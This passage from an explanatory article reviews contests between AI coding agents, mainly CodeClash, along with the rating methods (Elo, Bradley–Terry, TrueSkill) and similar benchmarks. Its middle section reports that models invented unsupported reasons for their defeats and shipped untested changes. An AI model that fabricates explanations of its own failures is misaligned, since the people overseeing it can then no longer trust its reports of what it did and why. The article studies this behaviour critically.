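| GPT-5 | 1360 | 1339 | 1199 | 1522 | 1599 | 1409 | 1293 |
| o3 | 1343 | 1357 | 1348 | 1576 | 1277 | 1338 | 1309 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1223 | 1253 | 1339 | 1111 | 1233 | 1033 | 1361 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 1200 | 1369 | 926 | 1185 | 1429 | 1217 | 1092 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1125 | 1115 | 1043 | 1186 | 978 | 1315 | 1044 |
| Grok Code Fast | 1004 | 833 | 1170 | 824 | 886 | 1033 | 1016 |
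| Qwen3-Coder | 952 | 860 | 929 | 784 | 945 | 890 | 1057 |

The overall ratings have margins of error of 16 to 20 points. The top three models are clearly ahead of the other five, but the order of those three is uncertain.

The ranking also changes a lot between arenas. Sonnet 4.5 came first in three but only fourth in Poker, where GPT-5 led by 170 points. GPT-5 Mini came second in BattleSnake and Poker and last in Core War. Sonnet 4.5 leads overall largely because of Core War. GPT-5's rating averages 1,432 across the other five arenas and Sonnet 4.5's averages 1,382, so a slightly different choice of arenas could have produced a different winner.

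### After a defeat

Models rarely recovered after they started losing. Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of all rounds but less than a third of the rounds that followed a loss. For o3, the win rate was 65% overall and 26% after a loss. After five losses in a row, Sonnet 4.5 won the next round less than 15% of the time, and every other model won it less than 10% of the time. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that models cannot reconsider a failed strategy or adapt to an opponent.

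Some of the drop would appear even if losing had no effect on later rounds, because a model loses most often to stronger opponents. Suppose a model plays three quarters of its tournaments against opponents it beats in 90% of rounds, and the rest against opponents it beats in 10%. If these chances never change, it wins 70% of all rounds, but only 30% of those that follow a loss and about 10% of those that follow five losses in a row. These hypothetical win rates are close to Sonnet 4.5's real ones.

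Models in CodeClash seldom turned a losing match around. But the opponent is also revising its program, so a model can improve in every round and still keep losing. To tell whether a model is learning, researchers would have to run its later programs against its earlier ones, or against an opponent that doesn't change.

Models also differed in when they did well. Sonnet 4.5 won more often as tournaments went on, while GPT-5 started strongly and lost ground.

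### Why the models changed their code

Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 read the records of the edit phases and judge how the models arrived at their changes. One question was whether each round's changes were grounded, meaning that something the model had seen, such as a log or a test result, could justify them. A low win rate alone did not count, because it does not show what went wrong. For this question, GPT-5 saw the models' commands and the results but not the models' explanations, so that a persuasive explanation could not influence its judgment.

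Most edits by the two Claude models were grounded. For each of the other six models, the edits were ungrounded in more than 65% of rounds, and for o3 in almost 80%. Many models read only the first lines of a log or calculated only their win rate for the last round.

Models also invented reasons for their defeats. Sonnet 4.5 gave a cause without evidence in more than 17% of rounds overall and in 46% of BattleSnake rounds. Typically, a model read the start of a single log and then explained how it had lost. In BattleSnake, the start of the log shows where the snakes began, not how one of them died.

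Most models also use changes in competition without testing them, although the instructions suggest running trial games or writing tests, and every model's folder contains the software for trial games. Sonnet 4.5 tested its changes in 56% of rounds, GPT-5 in 50%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 in about 20%. The true rates may be lower, because the judge was told to count a round as both grounded and tested if the model made no meaningful change to its program.

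#### Checking the judge

Three of the researchers answered the same questions for 100 edit phases, and Yang and colleagues compared the majority answer with GPT-5's. The last column shows how well the three researchers agreed with one another. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance.

| Question | Judge agrees with people | Kappa, judge and people | Kappa among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Were the changes grounded? | 91% | 0.82 | 0.77 |
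| Did the model invent a reason for losing? | 88% | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Did the model test its changes? | 94% | 0.85 | 0.77 |

The judge agreed with the majority at least as well as the people agreed with one another, which is good support for the general findings but weaker support for comparisons between models. The 100 records cover eight models and six arenas, or about two records for each combination, so the check could easily have missed a bias for or against one model. The judge, GPT-5, was also one of the competitors.

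When the judge and the people disagreed about invented reasons, it was more often the judge that reported one. Yang and colleagues conclude that their rates are, if anything, too low, but a judge that reports too many cases would make them too high.

#### Careless models that still won

These habits do not predict the ranking well. o3 came third overall although it had few grounded edits and tested its changes in only about one round in five. Sonnet 4.5 invented reasons for losing in nearly half of its BattleSnake rounds and still had the highest rating in that arena. A model may know from its training what a good snake program looks like, so it can make a useful change without learning anything from the logs. Its opponents were also mostly careless, so its own carelessness hurt it less than it would have against a methodical opponent.

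Yang and colleagues also found no correlation between a model's win rate and the number of files or lines it changed, the turns it took or the length of its explanations. o3 typically changed 51 lines per round, while the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder changed more than 400. Sonnet 4.5 usually took 23 turns, and GPT-5 and o3 about 15. With only eight models, though, the study could have detected only a strong correlation.

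Command-line errors explain little of the difference between models. About 84% to 90% of commands succeeded, depending on the model, and after a failed command, the next one succeeded more than 80% of the time.

### Growing clutter

The number of files that models created rose steadily from round to round. Sonnet 4.5 created more than 30 per tournament on average, GPT-5 created 21 and o3 fewer than five. Models never reused most of these files after the round in which they created them. In the tournament against Gemini 2.5 Pro, Sonnet 4.5 had 52 files by the last round, including 13 whose names began with "analyze_". Most of those 13 differed only in which log they read.

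Yang and colleagues contrast this with human projects, in which they say the number of files soon levels off, but they did not measure this with people playing the same games. The contest also gives a model little reason to tidy up, since a messy folder doesn't lower its score and 15 rounds may be too few for the mess to cause problems. The finding does show that models don't keep a project tidy on their own, which could matter in a program that people have to maintain for years.

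When the same two models played each other in ten BattleSnake tournaments, each model wrote a different program in every tournament, and its programs became less alike with each round. On a scale where 1 means identical text, GPT-5's programs had an average similarity of 0.41 after the first round and 0.16 after the last. Yang and colleagues call this creativity, but two programs with very different text can still follow the same strategy, and small early differences would tend to grow as the models kept adding code.

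### Letting models see the opponent's code

In one variant, each model received a copy of the program its opponent had used in the previous round. Each pair of models from Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro played ten tournaments. The game was Core War according to the paper's main text, but Halite according to its appendix. Halite fits the results better, because GPT-5 did best of the three both in this variant and in the ordinary Halite tournaments, but was far behind Sonnet 4.5 in the ordinary Core War tournaments.

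| Model | Rounds won | Change from hidden code | Rounds in which it looked at the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.6% | +7.8 points | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.2% | −1.8 points | 99.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.7% | −5.5 points | 52.9% |

Sonnet 4.5 looked at its opponent's code in nearly every round but won no more often than before. GPT-5 gained the most even though it rarely looked, so its improvement may be due to chance. Each model played only 20 tournaments, and rounds within a tournament tend to go the same way, so changes of this size are not strong evidence.

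Sonnet 4.5 apparently gained nothing from seeing its opponents' code, even though this let it test each new program against the opponent's last one as often as it liked before submitting. This suggests that a lack of information was not limiting its performance.

### Six rivals at once

In another variant, six of the models competed together in each Core War game, over 20 tournaments. They ranked in nearly the same order as in the two-player Core War tournaments, with Sonnet 4.5 first and o3 second. Only GPT-5 and Grok Code Fast swapped places, and their two-player ratings were 29 points apart.

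The six-player contests were less predictable, however. The winner changed from one round to the next 48.4% of the time, compared with 18.2% with two players. Some increase is inevitable with more possible winners. If winners were picked at random, the winner would change 83% of the time with six players and 50% with two. But even relative to those figures, the winner changed more often with six.

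Yang and colleagues also report that tournament winners took 28.6% of the points with six players and 78.0% with two. Equal shares would be 16.7% and 50%, respectively, so winners took roughly 1.6 to 1.7 times an equal share in both cases.

### Against programs written by people

RobotRumble has a public leaderboard for human programmers. As of 31 October 2025, the best program on it with published code was gigachad. Yang and colleagues entered gigachad in ten tournaments against Sonnet 4.5, which had the highest RobotRumble rating of the eight models. Nobody changed gigachad between rounds, so Sonnet 4.5 had 15 rounds to work out how to beat the same program.

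Sonnet 4.5 lost all 150 rounds against gigachad, a bot written by a person, and won none of the 37,500 games (250 per round). In contests between models, a model can keep losing because its opponent is also improving, but gigachad did not change between rounds. The comparison doesn't show how much faster or better a person works, because gigachad's author may have spent far more time on it than the model had. It also covers only one model, one game and one opponent.

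#### The ladder

CodeClash Ladder, a later addition, tests models against human-written programs of different strengths. Yang and colleagues collected 58 programs for RobotRumble and 264 for Core War, and ranked each set by having every program play every other. A model starts with a copy of the weakest program and plays the others from weakest to strongest, with seven rounds against each. It keeps its code from one opponent to the next, and its attempt ends when it fails to advance.

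The ladder's opponents don't change, so a model's score doesn't depend on which other models took part, as it does in the main contest. The ladder also costs less, because it runs one model instead of two.

To advance, a model has to win the last of seven rounds and at least three rounds in total, because the rule requires more wins than a third of seven, rounded down. It can therefore lose four rounds and still advance. Yang and colleagues describe the rule as stricter than a majority, but it is more lenient unless they meant a different formula.

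A model's score is the rank of the strongest program it beat. According to the paper's appendix, the ranks run from weakest to strongest, and a rise from 43 to 44 counts as a slight improvement. The appendix gives the best scores of three models over several attempts: 205, 233 and 260 out of 264 in Core War, and 43, 54 and 57 out of 58 in RobotRumble. If the ranks do run in that order, all three models beat most of the human programs, and one beat every RobotRumble program except the strongest.

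These scores are hard to reconcile with the other results. Sonnet 4.5 scored lowest of the three in both games, although it was the best of the eight models at both in the main contest. Yet Yang and colleagues say the ladder and the main ranking broadly agree. The project's launch post, *But we code to achieve goals*, also says that in one arena even the worst program on the human leaderboard was far better than the best model.

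The conflict would mostly disappear if rank 1 were the strongest program. Sonnet 4.5 would then be the best of the three models, and would have got past only the weakest 60 of the 264 Core War programs and the weakest 16 of the 58 RobotRumble programs. Even that could be partly because the ladder gives each model a human program to start from. The pattern of results supports this reading, but the written definition supports the opposite one. Unless Yang and colleagues clarify the numbering, the defeat by gigachad is better evidence than the ladder ranks of how these models compared with skilled programmers.

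### Do the results depend on the scaffold?

Yang and colleagues argue that a different scaffold would not have changed the ranking. In their most direct test, they repeated the ladder for three models with SWE-agent, a scaffold with more tools, including a file editor and a way to search code by its structure. The score stayed the same in four of the six combinations of model and game, and changed by one or two ranks in the other two.

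This is good evidence that a few extra tools make no difference in these games. The models rarely used the search tools, probably because the folders were small enough to search from the command line. But a scaffold can also change what a model remembers, which made a large difference on ARC-AGI-3. CodeClash deliberately erases the model's memory after every round. A scaffold that kept it might have helped models avoid repeating mistakes, some more than others.

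Yang and colleagues also point out that most commands succeeded and that the main weaknesses were strategic. A tool that checks code for errors would not stop a model from misreading a log, but a tool that summarised the logs might.

The CodeClash paper says that its ladder still produces a similar ranking with seven rounds per opponent instead of 15, but this depends on which way the ranks run. It also describes the instructions as too brief to favour any model. It reports no trials with different instructions or with more than 30 turns per round, although some models often used all 30. The results seem robust to a change of tools, but nobody has shown the same for memory, turn limit or instructions.

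### What small games show about software work

CodeClash resembles ordinary software work in that the model has to decide for itself what to change, then work with the results in the next round. But other parts of the job are much easier in the games. A model can test a new snake program in hundreds of trial games before anyone else sees it, whereas a company may wait weeks to learn whether a change kept more customers, and a bad change can drive some away. The goal is also simple and fixed. A snake program never has to be secure, cheap to run and pleasant to use at the same time, and no customer changes their mind about what it should do. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the arenas are smaller and more self-contained than most real software, and hope to add settings with several objectives.

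The findings about behaviour probably apply more widely than the ranking. A model that doesn't test its changes to a snake program, even when testing is easy and the instructions suggest it, may well skip testing elsewhere. But a model's rating did not carry over reliably even from one game to another, so it is a poor guide to how well the model would build a payment system.

Both kinds of finding describe models from 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since then. The version of the paper that Yang and colleagues presented at ICML in 2026 still covers the same eight models, as did the project's public leaderboard in March 2026, with slightly different ratings. By July, Yang and colleagues had added three arenas to the software, two of them closer to practical work. In one, programs negotiate trades in a simulated supply chain to make the most profit, and in the other they defend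 a simulated drone network against cyberattacks. The project's front page mentioned further studies in progress but gave no ratings for the new arenas and no date for testing newer models.

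## What does a rating from a contest measure?

CodeClash's ratings summarize who beat whom. A reader can use two ratings to calculate how likely one competitor is to beat the other, but can't tell from them whether either is good. Arpad Elo devised the method to rate chess players.

### From strength to a prediction

Suppose every competitor has a strength, s, and A's odds of beating B are s_A to s_B. If A is three times as strong as B, it wins three matches out of four. In general:

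P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B) = 1 / (1 + s_B / s_A)

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Strengths can differ by factors of thousands, so Elo ratings use a logarithmic scale on which s = 10^(R/400). Substituting this into the formula gives:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The formula depends only on the gap between the two ratings. Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance of winning, and a 400-point gap gives the higher-rated side odds of ten to one, or about a 91% chance. The table applies the formula to the two highest-rated models in CodeClash.

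| Arena | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Predicted chance that Sonnet 4.5 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 1389 | 1360 | 54% |
| BattleSnake | 1470 | 1339 | 68% |
| Core War | 1641 | 1199 | 93% |
| Halite | 1408 | 1522 | 34% |
| Poker | 1248 | 1599 | 12% |
| RoboCode | 1361 | 1409 | 43% |
| RobotRumble | 1423 | 1293 | 68% |

Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 have nearly equal overall ratings, but Sonnet 4.5 should win almost every Core War tournament and GPT-5 should win 88% of the poker tournaments. Someone who wanted a poker program and chose by overall rating would pick the wrong model. The predictions for the six arenas average 53%, so the overall ratings summarize the arenas together fairly well but are a poor guide to most individual arenas.

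Newer models show the same pattern. In *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026) rated 39 models on ten games in Kaggle Game Arena, a Google platform where the models choose the moves themselves instead of writing programs. Overall, Claude Opus 5 had 248 points and GPT-5.6 Sol had 222, which again predicts a 54% win rate for Opus 5. But the chess ratings predict that Sol would win 93% of games against Opus 5, and the checkers ratings predict that Opus 5 would win 84%.

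### Fitting all the ratings at once

Chess federations traditionally update ratings after each game. The winner gains K × (1 − p) points and the loser loses the same number, where p is the winner's predicted chance of winning and K is a constant such as 32. With K = 32, the winner of a game between equally rated players gains 16 points. Updating after each game suits people, whose skill changes over the years, but the final ratings depend on K and on the order of the games.

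Yang and colleagues had all their results before they calculated any ratings, so they used maximum likelihood instead. This method finds the set of ratings that makes the actual results as probable as possible. For each pair, w_AB is the number of tournaments that A won against B, and the computer searches for the ratings that maximise the sum, over all pairs, of:

w_AB × log P(A beats B) + w_BA × log P(B beats A)

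If there are only two competitors and A wins seven tournaments out of ten, the best-fitting rating gap is the one that predicts a 70% win rate for A, which is 400 × log₁₀(7/3), or 147 points. With more competitors, usually no set of ratings matches the results of every pair. The best fit then makes each competitor's predicted total wins equal its actual total.

Predictions depend only on the gaps between ratings, so adding 100 points to every rating wouldn't change the predictions. Researchers therefore have to choose a reference point for the scale. Yang and colleagues set the average at 1200, whereas *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) set the weakest model's rating at zero. A rating of 1300 in one contest therefore can't be compared with a rating of 1300 in another.

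### How much could be luck

A bootstrap estimates how much the ratings would change if the contest took place again. It draws tournaments at random from the real list, putting each one back after drawing it, until the new list is as long as the original, so some tournaments can appear more than once and others not at all. It then refits the ratings to the new list and repeats the process many times. The middle 95% of a model's refitted ratings form its 95% interval.

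Yang and colleagues resampled their tournaments 1,000 times, and Sonnet 4.5 came first in about 90% of the resamples. When they instead generated new results from the fitted ratings, it came first in 84%. They resampled whole tournaments because the 15 rounds within a tournament tend to have similar results, so treating each round as separate evidence would have made the intervals too narrow.

These percentages account for luck within the six arenas but not for the choice of arenas. Sonnet 4.5's lead over GPT-5 averages 32 points across the six but ranges from −351 to +442. If the arenas were a random sample of possible games, the standard error of that average would be about 110 points. The results are therefore fair evidence that Sonnet 4.5 was slightly better overall at these six games, but almost no evidence that it would be better at six others.

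### Programs that beat each other in a circle

Suppose program A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. If every pair plays equally often, each program wins half its matches. The fit has to match those totals, so it gives all three the same rating and predicts a 50% chance of winning for each side in every match, although every result is certain. Playing more matches would narrow the intervals around the ratings but wouldn't improve the predictions.

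*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) describes a real circle among three programs that play the board game Go, in which each tended to beat one of the others and lose to the other. Two were versions of AlphaGo, one using a network that judges positions and the other a network that suggests moves, and the third was Zen.

| Match | Actual win rate of the first program | Elo prediction | Multidimensional Elo prediction |
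|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (positions) against AlphaGo (moves) | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| AlphaGo (moves) against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against AlphaGo (positions) | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo gives the wrong favourite in two of the three matches. Multidimensional Elo, which Balduzzi and colleagues propose as a replacement, gives the right favourite in all three.

Elo can also mispredict win rates when there is no circle. The Bradley–Terry model implies that odds multiply, so if A beats B at two to one and B beats C at three to one, A should beat C at six to one. In an example from *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. The order is consistent, but multiplying the odds gives A only a 57% chance against C. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real games are mostly like this, with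 a consistent order but odds that don't multiply, though it notes circles in StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Age of Empires II.

The best count of circles among language models comes from Werewolf, a game of hidden roles in which eight players try to work out who is lying. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found no circles among eight models over 31,472 games, but random samples of 1,000 of those games contained about two circles on average. Most circles in a small contest could therefore be due to chance. CodeClash has only ten tournaments per pair of models in each arena, which is too few to distinguish a weak circle from chance.

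### How the field affects a rating

Since the fit matches total wins, a competitor's rating depends on which opponents it happened to face. Return to the three programs in a circle and add an exact copy of C. B now has two opponents that it always beats, and A has two that always beat it. If the two copies of C split their own matches evenly, the fitted ratings become:

| Program | Rating before | Rating after |
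|---|---|---|
| A | 1200 | 1108 |
| B | 1200 | 1292 |
| C (each copy) | 1200 | 1200 |

The ratings now predict that B beats A 74% of the time, although none of the programs has changed and A still beats B every time. Exact copies are unlikely in a contest between AI companies, but several versions of one company's model may play alike and have a similar, milder effect.

In practice, adding new models to a contest may barely change the ranking of the existing ones. When 16 models joined the Kaggle contest, none of the 15 models that stayed unchanged moved more than one place relative to the others. The ratings are much less stable than the ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a chess rating of 189 in Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues' field of 11 models, but zero in the later field of 39, where it was the weakest model and so defined the bottom of the scale.

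### Alternatives to Elo

Multidimensional Elo gives each competitor its ordinary rating, r, plus at least two more numbers, x and y. With ratings on a natural-log scale, the prediction becomes:

log of A's odds against B = r_A − r_B + (x_A × y_B − y_A × x_B)

The extra numbers give each player a position on a plane. If A, B and C sit at equal distances around a circle, the last term favours A over B, B over C, and C over A. The predicted results become more certain as the players move further from the centre. This explains why the method did better on the Go programs, but Balduzzi and colleagues apparently tested it on the same results they had fitted, where extra numbers always improve the fit. The method also doesn't produce the single ranking that people usually want from a leaderboard. A related method, the disc rating, gives each player two scores, one for skill and one for consistency.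 *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) describes it as earlier work by other researchers.

Nash averaging, also from Balduzzi and colleagues, prevents copies of a competitor from changing the ratings. It finds a mixture of competitors that no other mixture can beat on average, then rates each competitor by its results against that mixture. For the three programs in a circle, the mixture is a third of each, and all three tie. If someone adds a copy of C, the two copies share C's third and the ratings stay the same. However, a small change in the results can abruptly change the mixture, and a program that beats all the others becomes the only opponent that counts.

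Voting methods are simpler. One of them, the Copeland score, counts how many opponents a competitor beats more often than not, ignoring the margins. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* gives an example in which C wins most of its matches against both A and B, but Elo rates A and C equally because A beats B more often than C does. The Copeland score puts C first. Which method is better depends on whether beating one opponent by a wide margin should make up for losing narrowly to another. On the Werewolf results, which had no circles of models each beating the next, Copeland scores and Elo put the eight models in the same order.

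### When everyone improves

If every program in a contest improved by the same amount, the win rates and ratings would stay the same. CodeClash's average rating would be 1200 however well or badly the programs worked. For the same reason, the ratings don't show whether the programs improved as a group during a tournament.

One solution is to keep the old programs. *CATArena* (Fu, Ding et al., 2026) plays each version of an agent's code against every other version from every round. With five agents and four rounds, there are 20 versions, and each plays the other 19. If the agents are improving together, the later versions will beat the earlier ones. *CATArena* fits a straight line to each agent's average results over the rounds and uses its slope to measure how fast the agent improves.

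Testing a program against old opponents also shows whether it has learned to beat its latest rival but forgotten how to beat the one before. *Digital Red Queen* (2026), which uses language models to evolve programs for Core War, tests each new program against all the previous champions for this reason. But beating them shows progress only relative to this group of programs, and an outside program might defeat them all.

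#### Fixed opponents

An anchor is an opponent or group of opponents whose skill stays the same, so that researchers can compare contests held at different times. The strongest anchor is a perfect player. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) used MoHex, a program that could play the board game Hex perfectly on boards up to nine by nine, and set its rating to zero so that every other rating measured the distance from perfect play.

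Most games have no perfect player. Plomecka and colleagues hold the average rating of their 15 unchanged models constant, which lets them follow the field over time but doesn't relate the ratings to human ability. Chess researchers often use Stockfish, a chess program with adjustable skill levels that have approximate human equivalents. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, who also used it, warn that the conversion is less reliable for models outside the range of those levels. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) surveys 13 papers on chess-playing language models and considers games against people the best method, but only one of the papers used it.

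CodeClash's human-written programs can serve as anchors if they are close enough in skill to the models. Sonnet 4.5 lost all ten tournaments to one of them, gigachad, which shows that gigachad was better but not by how much. The maximum-likelihood rating gap is infinite, because a larger gap always makes ten straight losses more probable. But the losses are also consistent (at the 95% level) with a true win rate for Sonnet 4.5 as high as 26%, or a gap of only 183 points.

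A match tells us most about the gap in skill between two sides when they are equally likely to win. The information it provides is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is one side's chance of winning, so one match between equals provides about as much as 25 matches that the favourite wins 99% of the time. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) found a similar effect when a model judge compared written answers with those of one fixed model, the anchor. Middling models made the best anchors, and very strong and very weak ones the worst. This favours rating agents against a ladder of human-written programs with a wide range of skill rather than a single champion.

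### Contests with three or more players

A six-player game produces a finishing order. Splitting that order into 15 separate pairs and fitting Elo ratings to them would overstate the evidence, because one lucky game would count as five victories for the winner.

TrueSkill, a system developed at Microsoft, treats the game as a single event. It describes each player's skill with a bell curve that has a mean, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, which measures the uncertainty. Each player's performance in a game is its skill plus some random variation, and the finishing order is the order of the performances. After the game, μ rises for players that finished higher than expected and falls for those that finished lower. As evidence accumulates, σ shrinks and each new result moves the estimate less. The chance that A finishes ahead of B is:

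Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(2β² + σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value, and β is the amount of random variation in a single performance. In CodeClash's six-player Core War games, Sonnet 4.5 had a μ of 28.4 and o3 had 27.1, each with an uncertainty of about 0.65. With TrueSkill's standard β of 4.17, Sonnet 4.5 would finish ahead of o3 about 58% of the time. The ratings use a different scale from Elo, and a gap of 1.3 here is a larger difference in skill than a gap of 1.3 in Elo.

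TrueSkill still gives each player one skill, so, like Elo, it can't represent a circle of players who each beat the next. It also doesn't allow for unequal roles, such as those in Werewolf, where a player's chance of winning depends partly on whether it is a werewolf or a villager. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues therefore compared models within each role and gave more weight to the roles that best separated strong models from weak ones. Their method ranked the models in the same order as Elo and OpenSkill, a system similar to TrueSkill, but separated the top models more clearly.

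### The case for contests

Despite these problems, contests are less prone to saturation than fixed benchmarks, because opponents get harder to beat as models improve. They also have no answer key that could leak into a model's training data. And a game with clear rules avoids a model judge's bias toward long or flattering answers.

Models can still memorise good play. In Kaggle's chess games, they all favoured the Sicilian Defence, a well-known opening. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues reran the contest from 20 opening positions and got nearly the same ranking, so memorised openings don't seem to have decided the ranking. Some games also limit how much a contest can measure. With perfect play, checkers is a draw and the first player wins Four in a Row, so a contest between perfect players would reveal nothing more about them.

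Contests also become expensive as more models enter, because eight models make 28 pairs and 39 make 741. Plomecka and colleagues saved money by scheduling fewer games between two models once it was clear which was better. Their ten-game contest cost about $1.4 million, compared with an estimated $3.8 million if every pair had played the full number of games.

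## What have other contests between AI agents found?

In some contests, as in CodeClash, models write programs that compete. In others, the models act directly, for example by running rival shops or football clubs.

### CATArena: starting well and getting better

Agents in CATArena revise their programs between rounds, as in CodeClash, but after each round they see every competitor's code as well as the results. Four of Fu and colleagues' six tasks are games (Gomoku, Texas Hold'em, chess and bridge). In the other two, agents write fast algorithms or speed up existing software.

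Initial skill is the average win rate of an agent's first program against the other agents' first programs:

initial skill = (sum of win rates against the other first programs) / (M − 1)

M is the number of agents. Improvement is the slope of the fitted line described earlier, where G is a program's average win rate against every other program from every round:

improvement = Σ (n − n̄)(Gₙ − Ḡ) / Σ (n − n̄)²

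Here n is the round, and n̄ and Ḡ are averages over the rounds. With four rounds, the formula simplifies to

(3 × (G₄ − G₁) + (G₃ − G₂)) / 10

An agent with win rates of 0.40, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.60 would have an improvement of 0.07, or seven percentage points per round.

The table gives the initial skill and improvement of six models that used the same simple scaffold. The last row, calculated from these figures, shows how closely the two measures correlate.

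| Model | Gomoku | Texas Hold'em | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.88, +0.030 | 0.58, +0.072 | 0.90, −0.061 |
| DeepSeek | 0.23, +0.014 | 0.01, +0.006 | 0.00, 0.000 |
| Doubao | 0.33, −0.046 | 0.04, −0.011 | 0.58, −0.214 |
| Gemini | 0.25, +0.156 | 0.01, +0.024 | 0.58, −0.158 |
| GPT | 0.48, +0.012 | 0.16, +0.025 | 0.38, −0.044 |
| Qwen | 0.85, −0.196 | 0.20, +0.019 | 0.58, −0.187 |
| Correlation | −0.55 | +0.89 | −0.48 |

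Fu and colleagues conclude that initial skill and improvement are only weakly related. Some of the correlations are positive and others negative, and with six models per game even a correlation of 0.55 could easily be due to chance. The high correlation for Hold'em depends mostly on Claude.

The two measures are also not fully independent. A lucky first program raises an agent's measured initial skill and lowers its measured improvement, because a higher G₁ reduces the slope. An agent that starts with a win rate of 0.90 also has little room to improve. In the main experiment, each agent went through the four rounds only once, so luck in the first round could strongly affect both measures.

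In chess, no model improved, and five models' later programs did worse than their earlier ones against the same set of opponents. The agents evidently replaced working programs with weaker ones without noticing. When Fu and colleagues extended two of the tasks to seven rounds, most of the gains came in the first four.

They also repeated the second round of two tasks without showing the agents their rivals' code. Agents wrote a better second program with the code than without it in five of 12 cases, and a worse one in the other seven. GPT's Gomoku program, for example, scored 0.48 when the model saw only its own results and 0.02 when it could also read its rivals' programs. Sonnet 4.5 also gained nothing from seeing its opponents' code in CodeClash.

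### Delivery companies written by models and students

Danassis (2025), in *Can Vibe Coding Beat Graduate CS Students?*, compared programs by models and by people on a problem from a postgraduate course at EPFL, a Swiss university. Each program runs a delivery company with two vehicles. An auctioneer offers parcels one at a time, each company states the payment it wants for delivering the parcel, and the lowest bid wins. After the auction, each company plans routes for the parcels it has won. The more profitable company wins the match:

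profit = sum of winning bids − delivery costs

A good bid depends on the parcels a company already has. If one of its vans is going from Zurich to Geneva, a parcel from Bern to Lausanne adds little to the cost, so the company can bid low and still make money. It may take an early parcel at a loss because the route will make later parcels cheaper to deliver. The program has to estimate these costs within a time limit, without knowing how many parcels are still to come.

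The contest had 40 programs written by models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and 17 written by people before language models could help. Students wrote 12 of the 17, and members of an EPFL laboratory wrote the other five as simple baselines. In 12 tournaments with nearly 40,000 matches in all, student programs consistently took the top five places. The simple baselines beat 33 of the 40 model-written programs.

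The students had two to three weeks and could earn extra course credit by winning. Danassis also selected the 12 programs from a larger class, so they may not represent the average student. The results show that the models wrote uncompetitive programs, but not that they would have lost to students with equally little time.

Another test partly avoids this problem. Danassis gave the best-performing model the winning student's program, the result of weeks of work, and asked the model to improve it. The model's version dropped to tenth place. As in CATArena's chess games, the model made a working program worse, and a few trial matches against the original would probably have revealed this.

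### One hour to write a StarCraft player

The models in the student tournament date from 2025. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) provides more recent evidence, from October 2026. Nine models wrote programs (bots) to play StarCraft: Brood War, a strategy game in which each side gathers resources, builds an army and tries to destroy the other's buildings. Each model had one hour and a starting bot that could only mine. The model could play practice games and read reports on them, and whatever was in its folder at the end of the hour was its entry.

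Each model did this five times. The resulting bots played 18 games against each of 13 fixed opponents, ten of them competitive bots written by people and three simple demonstration bots. The score is the percentage of games won.

GPT-6 Astra came first, and GPT-6.1 Sol came second at just over a tenth of the cost. Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 followed with scores between 37 and 39. These scores make the models look more competitive than they were, because a bot that beat only the three demonstration bots would score 23. If a model with a score of 38 won every game against those three, it won only about 19% of its games against the others.

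Astra won about 19 of its 270 games (7%) against the three strongest human-written bots. The comparison is unequal because the people who wrote those bots had no one-hour limit. But McPheeters notes that real StarCraft tournaments are much harder than these matches, which used only three maps and one of the game's three factions.

#### Practice against strong opponents

The best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it played against the seven strongest bots. Astra, Sol and Argon began playing these bots early in the hour, while still losing, whereas three of the lower-scoring models rarely or never played them. Fable 5.1 was an exception, scoring 37 after practising almost entirely against weaker bots.

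Practice may not have caused the higher scores, because a model that gets a working bot sooner has more time to practise and more reason to choose hard opponents. An examiner could test this by assigning the practice opponents at random. The models also practised against the same 13 bots that determine the score, so a model may have learned to beat these bots in particular. Testing the finished bots on opponents that no model had practised against would show how much of the skill carries over.

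#### The effect of the set-up

Astra and Opus 5.5 were practically tied in an earlier version of the contest, reported in *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026), where every model used the same scaffold at a lower reasoning setting. In the later version, each model used its own company's scaffold at its highest setting, and Opus 5.5 fell clearly behind Astra. The opponents and the scoring also changed, so nobody can tell which change widened the gap. The earlier version is a better test of the model itself than the later one, which tests the product a customer would use.

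Luck also affects the results. Argon's best and worst bots were 18 points apart, so if each model had made one attempt instead of five, Argon could have finished well above or below its rivals.

McPheeters replaced the first version's Elo ratings with win rates against the fixed opponents, so a model's score no longer changes when new models enter. The win rates can still saturate, but Astra's is only 7%.

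### When the opponent writes the tests

In SwingArena, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, one model writes a patch to fix a program and another writes tests to break the patch. The difficulty therefore rises as the models get better at testing, whereas SWE-bench's hidden tests stay the same.

This arrangement also makes faulty tests a bigger problem, because a model whose test wrongly rejects a correct patch would appear to have won. A win rate combines patching and testing skill, since a patch may survive because it is good or because the other model wrote weak tests. Separate scores for the two skills are easier to interpret.

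### Vending machines in the same street

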